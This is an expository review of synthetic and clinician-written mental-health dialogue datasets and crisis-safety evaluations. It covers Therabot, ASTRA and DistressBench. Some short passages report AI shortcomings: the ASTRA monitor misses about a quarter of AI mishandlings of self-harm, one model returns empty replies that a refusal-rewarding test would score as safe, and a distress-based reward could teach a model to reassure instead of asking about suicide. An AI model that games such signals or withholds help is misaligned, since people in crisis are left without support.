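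To measure variety, the researchers stretched or compressed every client's distress scores onto a common timeline and grouped the resulting curves into five patterns, such as early resolution and unresolved high distress. ESConv conversations fell into all five patterns, with no more than 30% in any one. In the two-model half of Baseline, 93% of conversations fell into unresolved high distress, and 57% of PsyChain conversations showed the same steady decline. Generating more conversations with the same method would add little variety, because most of them would take the same course.

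Varied wording can hide this sameness. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) compared counsellors' vocabulary in three datasets of human conversation and five synthetic ones. The human counsellors scored about a third lower than the synthetic ones on a standard measure of variety. Real counsellors repeat themselves, perhaps because they stay on one problem for longer.

### What counsellors do

Each counsellor message also received one of eight strategy labels, including question, reassurance, suggestion and self-disclosure. The two most common strategies made up 43.8% of counsellor messages in ESConv, while in the synthetic datasets the figure ranged from 58.7% (CACTUS) to 94.0% (PsychEval). Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that synthetic counsellors use a narrow range of strategies.

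However, the team's earlier data weakens that argument. In the real Crisis Text Line conversations that Gong and colleagues analysed for *EMPATH*, reassurance and questions together made up 61.7% of volunteers' messages, well within the synthetic range. Volunteers disclosed something about themselves in only 0.6% of messages, against 11.9% for ESConv supporters. The researchers acknowledge that peers talk about their own lives, while professional norms discourage it. Crisis counsellors may simply use a narrow range of responses.

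Questions made up about 24% of counsellors' messages in both real datasets, but less than 18% in six of the eight synthetic sets and under 5% in Dual Agent. Suggestions were more common in every synthetic set than in either real one. This is probably the most important difference in the comparison for safety behaviour, because a counsellor who suggests more and asks less is less likely to discover that someone is at risk.

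A scheme that gives each message one strategy label misses some of the strategies supporters use. According to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), 17.7% of supporters' messages in ESConv combine two or more strategies.

### Whether the counsellor's reply makes a difference

In a responsive conversation, what the counsellor does should help predict how the client feels next. Gong and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information, which is easiest to explain with a small invented example.

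Suppose a dataset contains 80 moments at which a client is highly distressed. The counsellor offers reassurance in 40 of them and asks a question in the other 40. Distress then falls after 30 of the reassurances but only 10 of the questions. Because distress fell in 40 of the 80 cases, someone who knew only that the client was distressed could expect to guess the outcome correctly half the time. Someone who also knew what the counsellor did could guess correctly three times in four. The counsellor's reply therefore provides 0.19 bits of information about the outcome, where 1 bit would mean that the reply determined it. If distress had fallen after 20 replies of each kind, the value would be 0.

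In general, let *Y* be the client's current level of distress (low, medium or high), *X* the counsellor's strategy and *Y*′ the client's next level. Then

*I*(*X*; *Y*′ | *Y*) = Σ *p*(*y*, *x*, *y*′) log₂ [*p*(*y*′ | *y*, *x*) / *p*(*y*′ | *y*)].

The fraction compares how likely the client's next distress level is when we know the counsellor's strategy with how likely it is when we do not. The measure is "conditional" because it compares only moments when clients were equally distressed.

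Chance and timing can both inflate the result. Any small sample contains chance patterns, so the researchers shuffled the counsellors' labels at random many times, recalculated the value each time and subtracted the average. If counsellors make suggestions near the end of a conversation and clients also cheer up near the end, the suggestions will seem to work even if the clients aren't responding to them. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only within the same fifth of a conversation, which removes most of this timing effect. They repeated the calculation with the counsellor's emotion in place of the strategy.

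| Dataset | Positive endings | Two commonest strategies | Bits from strategy | Bits from emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 67.3% | 43.8% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | 27.7% | 61.5% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | 56.9% | 52.5% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 58.7% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | 48.0% | 94.0% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 66.6% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 71.2% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
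| Zero-shot | 60.8% | 68.0% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent | 19.5% | 85.7% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Baseline, one model | 48.3% | 61.6% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Baseline, two models | 7.2% | 77.8% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Even in ESConv the effect is small. In the invented example, 0.039 bits would mean that distress fell after about 62% of reassurances and 38% of questions. Dual Agent's value would mean about 53% and 47%, which is almost no relationship. Such a low value is surprising for two models taking turns, since each reads and answers the other's messages.

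The emotion results support the researchers' conclusion fairly well. All eight synthetic sets score significantly below ESConv, and all score below AnnoMI and PsyDial, the two datasets with human counsellors. The comparison with PsyDial is doubtful evidence, though, because GPT-4o could see the counsellors' replies when it wrote the clients' messages, and the replies were then adjusted to fit.

The strategy results are less convincing. CACTUS matches ESConv, and PsychEval is not significantly lower. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that one model wrote both sides to a plan, so the client's apparent responses were planned in advance. That may be right, but it means a high score counts as responsiveness in one dataset and as an artefact in another. AnnoMI, in which both speakers are human, also scores below four of the synthetic sets, so a low score alone can't show that a conversation is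 artificial.

### What better prompts can fix

If the conversations lacked these qualities only because the prompt didn't ask for them, adding them to the prompt should help. Gong and colleagues wrote five additions to their one-model prompt, each aimed at a different weakness. One was an instruction that clients should not recover merely because the conversation is nearly over. Another was to make each client message depend on how warm and well judged the counsellor's last message was. For each measure, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the relevant addition.

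| Measure | Original prompt | With addition | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive endings | 53% | 58% | 67.3% |
| Point of first recovery (0 is the start, 1 the end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Share of improvement in the last fifth | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Evenness of strategies (1 is perfectly even) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Bits from strategy | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Bits from emotion | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
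| Average change in distress after a counsellor message | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The additions brought the timing of recovery closer to ESConv's, but responsiveness remained far below ESConv's. Some of the apparent gains are too small to trust. With 100 conversations in each group, a five-point difference in positive endings would arise by chance about half the time.

Newer models did no better. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the additions brought none of them even 15% closer to ESConv on either measure of responsiveness. The effect on timing was also mixed. All three models spread the improvement more evenly over the conversation, but in GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini the point of first recovery moved away from ESConv's. With the original prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote less varied clients than GPT-4o, with 72% of its conversations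 following a single pattern, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's.

Adding a few sentences to the prompt was not enough in this experiment, but other remedies might still work. Most of the revised prompts kept the original timetable of numbered messages, which conflicts with the request to respond turn by turn. One model also wrote each conversation in a single pass, so there was no second speaker to respond to. The researchers did not test the additions with two models.

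### How far ESConv can stand for real support

Every comparison so far treats ESConv as the standard, which is an odd choice for crisis conversations because the supporters were trained peers, not crisis counsellors, and both sides were paid. Gong and colleagues say that ESConv is not a crisis corpus. They treat it as a conservative public reference point for real support, not as a substitute for private crisis-line data.

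The positive endings are also partly due to selection. Liu and colleagues wanted examples of effective support, so they chose which conversations to keep largely by survey answers and message length. One criterion was that the person seeking help rated their negative emotion at least one point lower afterwards, on a five-point scale. In the conversations they kept, the average rating fell from 4.04 to 2.14. A synthetic set with fewer positive endings than ESConv might be closer to ordinary support, since many ordinary conversations don't help.

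AnnoMI and ESConv both contain real conversations, yet they differ significantly on most of the study's measures. AnnoMI's clients are mostly discussing a habit they might change, such as drinking, and are often not in acute distress. Conversations with different purposes can evidently differ as much as real and synthetic ones do.

PsyDial, PsychEval and SimPsyDial are in Chinese, and a model translated them into English before Luna labelled them. Gong and colleagues warn that translation may smooth out emotional distinctions. Translation can't explain the results for Gong and colleagues' own datasets, which were in English from the start.

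### Synthetic chats beside real crisis conversations

*EMPATH* is the more relevant comparison because its real conversations came from people who had contacted Crisis Text Line. Gong and colleagues compared the 2,478 grief conversations with synthetic ones that the same three models wrote, again using both the one-model and the two-model method.

Distress was persistent in the real conversations and even more so in the synthetic ones. After a negative message, the same person's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time for real texters and 89.4% for synthetic clients. The synthetic clients also moved directly from a negative to a positive emotion less often (10.3% of the time, compared with 14.9%). In the real conversations, "hopeless" was the most common label, covering a quarter of texters' messages, but hope appeared in the middle of conversations as well as at the end. The real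 conversations were divided almost equally among five patterns of recovery, whereas 64% of the two-model conversations ended in unresolved high distress, partly because of how the researchers stopped them.

The gap in persistence may be partly an artefact. The researchers gave the labelling model the five preceding messages for real conversations but ten for synthetic ones, and in their tests, giving it context made negative labels much more persistent. The topics also differed, as all the real conversations were about grief, while some synthetic clients were worried about things like exams or work.

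The valence list also fits grief badly because it treats "longing" as a positive emotion, so a message about missing someone who has died could count as an improvement. *EMPATH* also gave self-doubt and self-awareness one shared label with a positive score, but the later study separated them.

African American Language also complicates the comparison, because the model sometimes mislabels it, as it did when it labelled the lonely texter hopeful. Gong and colleagues estimate that this was the most likely variety of English in about 6% of texts, and very probable in less than 1%, but they accept that the labels for such messages are likely to be unreliable. The errors may barely change the averages, but if a developer used the same labels to choose training examples or detect risk, they would mainly affect texters who write this way.

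In one pair of excerpts relevant to escalation, a real volunteer offered a bereaved parent an online community for people who had lost a child, and explained why it might help. A synthetic volunteer listed the 988 line and the emergency room, and the client replied that it probably wouldn't get that bad. Both responses count as "information". A long list of emergency options is easy to dismiss when it is unrelated to what the person has just said, though 988 would be the right answer for someone in immediate danger. The pair is only an illustration.

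### Therapy sessions on video

In an earlier paper, *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared therapy conversations instead of crisis support. They transcribed 76 videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from sites such as YouTube to build the RealCBT dataset. They then compared 58 of these sessions with ten matched samples from CACTUS, scoring emotion with a word list instead of a language model.

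Real sessions varied much more than synthetic ones in arousal, meaning how agitated or calm the language is. Real counsellors also varied more in how positive their language was. The clearest difference between real and synthetic clients was that, after an emotional shift, synthetic clients returned to their usual level of positive or negative language faster in all ten samples. Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate counsellors better than they imitate clients.

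They also compared the emotional course of pairs of sessions. The correlation in how positive clients' language was came to 0.014 between real and synthetic clients, and 0.015 between one real client and another. A perfect imitation would therefore have scored no higher, so the low correlation is not evidence, as they take it to be, that synthetic clients fail to reproduce real emotional change. The correlation of 0.215 between synthetic clients is more informative because it shows that they resemble one another more than real people do, which is consistent with the lack of variety in the ten-dataset study.

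Some of the clients in RealCBT may be actors. The researchers judged the credibility of its videos by details such as views, likes and who owned the channel, none of which can show whether a client was a real patient.

### Whether the differences matter for escalation

None of these studies measured whether a counsellor recognised risk or escalated, and distress scores are a poor substitute. For example, the user who had found a home for the cat and remarked on feeling calm would probably be labelled "serenity", which has a distress score of 0.15, low enough to meet the study's definition of recovery.

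Good safety behaviour can also make the scores worse. In the Crisis Text Line conversations, distress rose slightly on average after questions. Gong and colleagues suggest that this is because questions invite people to say more, and don't treat it as a sign that asking is harmful. In the later study, however, they propose using emotion labels and recovery patterns as a training signal, for instance in reinforcement learning. If that signal rewarded an immediate fall in distress, a model could learn to reassure people instead of asking whether they are thinking about suicide.

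People often reveal risk gradually, and whether they reveal it can depend on what the counsellor asks. If a synthetic client's next message has little to do with the counsellor's last question, the data contains few examples of a good question bringing out hidden risk. A model trained on it might recognise an explicit statement of risk but be bad at finding risk the client hasn't stated.

However, escalation may depend on only a few messages, in which the model notices a warning sign, asks about it and names a suitable source of help. It might learn to do this from short, accurate examples even if the rest of the conversation were unrealistic. To test this, researchers could train the same model on datasets that differ in responsiveness and compare how it escalates in realistic conversations. Gong and colleagues did not train any models on the datasets they compared.

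### CounselTraj: planning the conversation first

In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) tried to make synthetic conversations develop more like real ones by planning their course in advance. They had noticed that human clients tend to write short messages at first, longer ones in the middle and short ones again at the end. Synthetic clients explain almost everything at the beginning, rarely give one-word answers and are too quick to agree or say they feel better.

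The researchers began with KokoroChat, a Japanese dataset in which trained counsellors play both roles in hour-long text sessions. They chose 1,006 long sessions that the participants playing the clients had rated highly, then proceeded as follows:

1. A language model labels what each message does, such as hesitating, giving a simple answer, asking an open question or reflecting a feeling.
2. Another model condenses each session into a short Chinese dialogue, like those in existing synthetic corpora.
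3. A smaller model learns to predict the full sequence of labels from the short dialogue.
4. For a new synthetic dialogue, this planner produces a sequence for both speakers.
5. A language model expands the dialogue, using the sequence as a flexible guide.

Qi and Inaba tested CounselTraj on 600 dialogues from three Chinese corpora. Two LLM judges scored the dialogues from 0 to 5. The originals averaged 2.36, versions by a model told only to lengthen them averaged 2.43, and CounselTraj's versions averaged 4.24. Dialogues written to a plan for a different conversation averaged 3.41, so more than half of CounselTraj's improvement over simple lengthening came from having any plan at all.

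Three psychology students preferred the CounselTraj versions to the originals in 71% to 76% of comparisons. CounselTraj won 28% of comparisons against dialogues from professional counselling books, tied 26% and lost 46%. This is a respectable result for a cheap automatic method, though textbook dialogues are polished examples.

The planner makes the order of questions, answers and hesitations more natural, but this is not the problem that proved hardest in the ten-dataset study. It still sets the client's reactions before the counsellor says anything. The writing model can depart from the plan, and only 58% of the labelled messages in the finished dialogues matched it in order, but Qi and Inaba did not test whether clients respond more closely to what counsellors say.

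Qi and Inaba used the method to produce 10,964 dialogues and fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, on them. In simulated sessions, LLM judges gave the fine-tuned model 4.70 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for the best of nine other Chinese counselling models. The comparison omits Qwen3.5 9B before fine-tuning, so the lead could come partly from a newer base model. When the judges marked single replies, the fine-tuned model scored 3.34 overall against 3.24 for the same rival, and it scored lower than that rival on open questions (2.55 against 3.16) and guiding questions. Qi and Inaba say the model should not be used for crisis intervention.

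## Training dialogues written by clinicians: Therabot

Synthetic clients tend to say too much too soon, and their replies often have little to do with what the counsellor just said. Developers can have people who know therapy write both sides of the dialogue instead of asking a model to imagine the client. The best-known attempt is Therabot, a therapy chatbot that the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began developing at Dartmouth College in 2019. They started writing their own dialogues only after two other sources had failed.

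### Two false starts

Jacobson described the failures in Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), a podcast interview. The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online forums where people with mental health problems support one another. Research on similar forums, notably for cancer survivors, had found that taking part can improve mental health. But when the researchers typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model replied as if it were another depressed person, who could hardly get out of bed and wanted their life to be over. Such a reply might show someone on a forum that they aren't alone, but it is dangerous coming from a chatbot.

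The team then trained a new model on thousands of videos made for training therapists, some with consenting patients and some with actors. This model answered the same message with "Mm-hmm". It often traced the user's problems to their parents within about five turns. Clinicians found only about one reply in ten acceptable.

Jacobson concluded that both models had copied their data faithfully and that the data was unsuitable. In person, "Mm-hmm" comes with a nod and an attentive face. In text, it doesn't answer a depressed person who has asked what to do, although some counsellors do type it in sessions, as PsyDial's source material shows.

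### Writing both sides by hand

The team wrote its third dataset itself. The writers went chapter by chapter through treatment manuals for therapies that had succeeded in randomised trials, and picked out techniques that would work in a text chat. They then invented a client with a problem and a personality, and wrote the client's messages and the best reply they could think of to each one. A second member of the team reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training data.

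Psychiatric News attributes the dialogues to an expert team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Jacobson says the writers also included postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates. "Clinician-written" is therefore a loose description of Therabot's data, since students may have written much of it, with more experienced colleagues checking their work.

By 2025 more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. That total seems to cover the whole project and not just the writing. The size of the dataset is less clear. When the interviewer suggested that the team had written the equivalent of thousands of hours of sessions, Jacobson answered "hundreds of thousands", which would be more hours than the team had spent on the project.

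About six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the team judged that nine in ten replies were what it wanted, as Jacobson also says in Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). The rise from one in ten is the best evidence that the new dialogues helped, but it is weak because the team rated its own chatbot's replies and has not said whether the underlying model stayed the same.

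The team spent most of the next two years on safety. They tried to make the model give harmful answers, for example by asking for help with losing weight, which most chatbots will give even to someone with an eating disorder. They also raised the ethics of suicide, to check that the model would not strengthen a person's intent. Each time the model failed, they added training data, and they continued until they found no more failures.

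In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson told Hepburn that a lot of the training data teaches Therabot to support someone in crisis without ending the conversation. He reasons that a person who is willing to talk to the chatbot may refuse every other kind of help.

### The 2025 trial

In March 2025, Dartmouth researchers published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News they reported their own symptoms.

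The researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list, who could seek treatment elsewhere. For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day to start a conversation. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

Depression symptoms in the Therabot group fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These are changes from each person's own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Therabot group also improved significantly more than the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Jacobson likens the benefit to that of good outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist.

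A separate classifier checked users' messages to Therabot for signs of risk. When it found any, the app flashed a red button that offered a direct connection to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line. The classifier also alerted the research team, and a staff member would call or text the user, as Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Therabot continued the conversation in the meantime. Staff also read every message in close to real time. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson himself usually read each one within about an hour.

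Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Jacobson says that Therabot gave appropriate support in crises and that staff contacted those users to make sure they had further help, so the 15 safety interventions were not all chatbot failures. Some of the 13 corrections were for medical advice, for example to people who described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but Therabot should have sent them to a doctor.

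About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. There was roughly one correction per 2,000 messages, which is a good record for conversation in general. It is much weaker evidence about crises, because even if Therabot had replied well in all 15 safety cases, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 18%.

### Why the trial cannot credit the training data

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list that had no chatbot, so it tested whether Therabot is better than nothing. Therabot combined fine-tuned models, a risk classifier, a crisis button and staff who monitored conversations. If a user in crisis reached help, any of these could be the reason.

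The underlying models are another possible cause. The trial used versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two open-weight models, fine-tuned on the team's dialogues. Both models had already received general training, and no group in the trial used either one without that fine-tuning. Valley News (2026) reports that Heinz said the team trained its model from scratch, which conflicts with Jacobson's more detailed account.

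The main outcomes were also symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. A chatbot can relieve these in most users and still respond badly to the few who are in danger. To isolate the effect of the dialogues, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, keep the other safeguards the same, and compare how the two versions reply to the same messages about risk. This need not put anyone in danger, because the messages don't have to come from real users.

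### What has followed

Jacobson said in 2025 that he wanted a larger trial before any release, and that he hoped to compare Therabot directly with human therapists. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (July 2026) reported that several trials were finishing or about to start, but gave results only from the 2025 trial. It also reported that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring Therabot into use. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only to participants in approved studies.

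One of the newer studies tests Therabot-CALM, a version for people with cannabis use disorder who also have anxiety or depression. Clinical Trials Finder's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression* lists 15 participants in a single group, starting in April 2025. According to TrialX, the researchers interview participants about the app and use their feedback to fine-tune it before the four-week trial begins. This is a sensible way to correct the writers' mistakes about their users, but a study with 15 people and no control group can't establish what effect the training data has.

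### Acted sessions: AnnoMI

Therapists can also act out a conversation instead of writing it. AnnoMI is a public dataset of 133 such sessions in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking or drinking. According to *PhilHumans* (2024), its creators transcribed professionally produced demonstration videos with the owners' consent. Therapists then labelled each thing the counsellor did and noted whether each client remark leaned towards change, against it or neither way.

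Acted sessions capture the hesitation, repetition and interruptions that a written script easily loses, and their clients often argue against changing, unlike most synthetic clients. AnnoMI has 110 sessions that demonstrate good motivational interviewing and 23 that demonstrate poor work. The quality labels come from the videos' titles and descriptions, according to *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025), so the poor sessions are mostly counselling performed badly on purpose. A tired or distracted counsellor's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

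For crisis work, the larger limitation is the clients. Gong and colleagues note that many are not in acute distress, and the clients are actors, so none of them is really deciding whether it's safe to admit something. A demonstration also has to show its technique within the length of a video.

Developers then discard some of what the acted sessions captured. *VERVE* (2023), which rewrites counsellors' replies to reflect what the client has said, reduced AnnoMI's sessions to single exchanges. It removed common hesitations, interrupted remarks, client remarks of fewer than 16 words and counsellor replies of fewer than five. These filters suit its purpose and would have kept replies such as "Mm-hmm" out of Therabot's training data, but they would also remove a client's "I don't know" in answer to a question about suicide.

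### ASTRA: 100 conversations by three clinicians

Clinicians can also write bad replies deliberately to test whether a monitor detects them. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* to test ASTRA, a program that reads a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist and checks it for eight kinds of risk. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations of roughly 15 to 60 turns. All three had reviewed real conversations between people and an AI therapist in an earlier study. They were told to make about half of the risks obvious and half subtle, and to leave some conversations without any.

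ASTRA is a detailed prompt for GPT-5, which answers yes or no for each kind of risk. Two people who had not written the conversations marked them independently using the same prompt, and a third settled their disagreements on 49 of the 800 judgements. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Szoke and colleagues report.

| Risk | Conversations containing it | Detected | False alarms | Kappa |
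|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 21 | 0 | 1.00 |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 17 | 16 | 2 | 0.90 |
| User flirts | 16 | 16 | 2 | 0.93 |
| User misuses the tool, e.g. for entertainment | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0.82 |
| AI encourages self-harm or responds badly to it | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0.81 |
| AI encourages harm to others or responds badly to it | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0.92 |
| AI flirts | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0.96 |
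| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 25 | 17 | 1 | 0.74 |

ASTRA detected every user at risk of self-harm but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist handled self-harm badly. The second result matters more for judging safety behaviour, because a company that relied on ASTRA would often wrongly conclude that its chatbot had responded well to users at risk.

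The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. The paper's examples of subtle risk are a user who calls life pointless and one who thinks about not waking up. The second is almost explicit passive suicidal ideation, which is far easier to recognise than the risk in a user who has rehomed their cat and wants help with a letter. The test also had only 79 conversations without self-harm, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 4 or 5%. At that rate, most alarms could be false in ordinary use, where thoughts of self-harm are much rarer than in this test.

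Szoke and colleagues did not test ASTRA on real conversations, because these are confidential and rarely contain risk. They warn against treating their results as evidence that ASTRA is ready for use.

### What clinicians gain and lose by inventing the client

The main advantage of writing dialogues by hand is that a team can include the reply a clinician would want rather than the one somebody happened to give. The team can also write dialogues to correct a particular weakness, as Dartmouth's did when its model helped with unsafe weight loss. Handwritten dialogues also don't expose patients' private information. Szoke and colleagues needed no ethics review for their conversations and published a sample of them. Dartmouth has never trained Therabot on the real conversations from its studies. Heinz told Valley News that doing so would require every participant's consent and that removing names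 would not be enough.

Dialogues written by clinicians contain only what their writers thought of. More than 100 people worked on Therabot for years, yet Jacobson says that nobody on the team expected users to ask about their medical symptoms. The team found this out only when real users did so. ASTRA's test conversations depend on the imagination of three people, who will have had their own ideas of how someone hints at suicide. Test items that clinicians write for chatbots may also miss things that real users say.

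A person who writes both sides of a dialogue also knows what the client is hiding, and the same problem arises when a single language model writes the whole script. The trained counsellors in KokoroChat avoided this by each playing one role in a live chat. The client's language is probably too tidy as well. People in distress send half-finished messages and change the subject, but an author illustrating a chapter of a treatment manual has little reason to write a client who does.

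Writing these dialogues is also tedious, as another Dartmouth project shows. Evergreen, a wellness chatbot for the college's students, comes partly from the same research centre as Therabot. The project pays students $16.50 an hour to write fictional conversations of 100 or more messages. Dartmouth expected the student team to spend more than 100,000 hours on the chatbot's language and design (*Announcing Evergreen, an AI Tool for Student Well-Being*, 2025). When the project launched, the team had finished 210 dialogues, according to the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2025).

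Students used AI for some of the later dialogues, against the project's rules. Four current and former writers admitted this in The Dartmouth's *‘It’s free money’* (2026). One had rushed to meet her quota on a Saturday night. Another said that his AI-written dialogues got higher ratings than his own. The newspaper saw one of these AI-written dialogues. Two student reviewers had rated it four and three out of five, and neither had flagged it.

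Evergreen's director, Lisa Marsch, says that experts must approve every dialogue and that reviewers stop any that look AI-generated. A former reviewer said AI-generated dialogues were very easy to spot because they all looked the same, and that the project had fired many people for submitting them. There is no evidence that this happened with Therabot, whose team wrote much of its data before ChatGPT existed. But a developer who commissions hand-written dialogues today may unknowingly receive synthetic ones. Billed hours don't prove that a person wrote a dialogue, since the same reviewer said some students logged four hours for one that had taken ten minutes.

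## Fixed test conversations with clinicians' marking criteria: DistressBench and MentalHealthBench

Clinicians can also write only the user's messages and let a chatbot write the replies. Every chatbot then receives the same messages, so developers can compare the chatbots, and clinicians can write a rubric for each conversation. Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a test of this kind for suicide and self-harm.

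*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 English conversations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, following guidelines that asked for imperfect syntax, unstable emotions and everyday wording. This should make the users less tidy than the clients in a treatment manual. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal ideation, planning, psychosis, eating disorders and grief. The user is under 18 in 29% of them and states their distress openly in 77%. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in 416 of the other 419.

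### How DistressBench scores a reply

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, for a total of 6,901. The clinician weights each criterion from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The criteria fall into seven groups, including recognising the crisis, showing compassion and offering resources.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, drafted the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then revised them heavily. In the 659 conversations for which the original drafts still exist, clinicians kept only 531 of the 4,613 drafted criteria word for word and added 1,731 of their own. The drafts still influenced the finished rubrics. The model always proposed one criterion from each group, including one for a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a clinician, and 669 of the finished rubrics still include a criterion for this disclaimer.

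During the test, the chatbot answers each of the user's messages in turn. Three LLM judges read the whole conversation but mark only the last reply, deciding whether it meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is

*S* = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if at least two judges say the reply meets it and 0 otherwise.

The user in this example has rehomed their cat, feels calm and wants help with a letter to their sister. Reply A is "I can't help with that. If you're struggling, call 988." Reply B asks whether the user is thinking about suicide and doesn't help with the letter yet, but it doesn't suggest anyone to contact. A clinician might weight three criteria as follows.

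| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | 20 | Not met | Met |
| Does not draft the letter before the user answers | 5 | Met | Met |
| Offers a specific route to human help | 15 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 40 | 20/40 = 50% | 25/40 = 62.5% |

With equal weights, both replies would score 67%. The weights give them different scores, but they also reflect one clinician's view that asking matters more than referring. Each model answers every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average across all attempts.

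### What the 25 models did

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the models, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the lowest, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%. Muse Spark 1.2 met the whole rubric in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

| Group of criteria | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
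| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Gives steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were therefore good at avoiding harm but much less reliable at giving practical help. A test that checks only for harmful content would miss most of the difference between the models. The low score for disclaimers is less worrying, because the drafting model's template partly explains why that criterion is so common. Excluding the disclaimer criterion raises scores by at most 3.9 percentage points and does not change the ranking.

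Models scored about the same when the danger was more immediate, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already acting on it.

Muse Spark 1.2's lead comes partly from writing more. Its median reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first to seventh. They warn that the adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line and making a safety plan take up space. But the scoring doesn't penalise replies that someone in crisis would struggle to read.

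Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The evidence suggests that a filter outside the model caused this, though the researchers could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. Empty replies score zero on DistressBench, though a test that rewards refusal would have counted them as safe.

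### The gap between recognition and action

Reply B in the example recognises the risk but doesn't escalate. Rein and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 36,337 scored conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model missed at least one criterion about resources. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

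It would be easy to read this as a third of people in crisis getting no referral, which is wrong. A model can miss a resource criterion by suggesting "a professional" when the clinician wanted a particular service, or by naming 988 but leaving out another safety step. Rein and colleagues therefore examined a random 200 of the conversations with a gap:

| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 |
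|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Only 11 of these 200 conversations (5.5%) offered no route to human help. Since the gap affects 35.3% of recognised crises, a model offered nobody to contact in about 2% of them. With sampling error, the 5.5% could be anywhere from 3.1% to 9.6%, so the combined figure could be between about 1% and 3%. The combined figure excludes conversations in which the model failed to recognise the crisis, where referrals may well be rarer.

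A language model did the first round of this coding. A researcher then coded 20 of the conversations without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of codes matched in 19 on whether the chatbot had offered any route. No clinician checked whether the routes were adequate.

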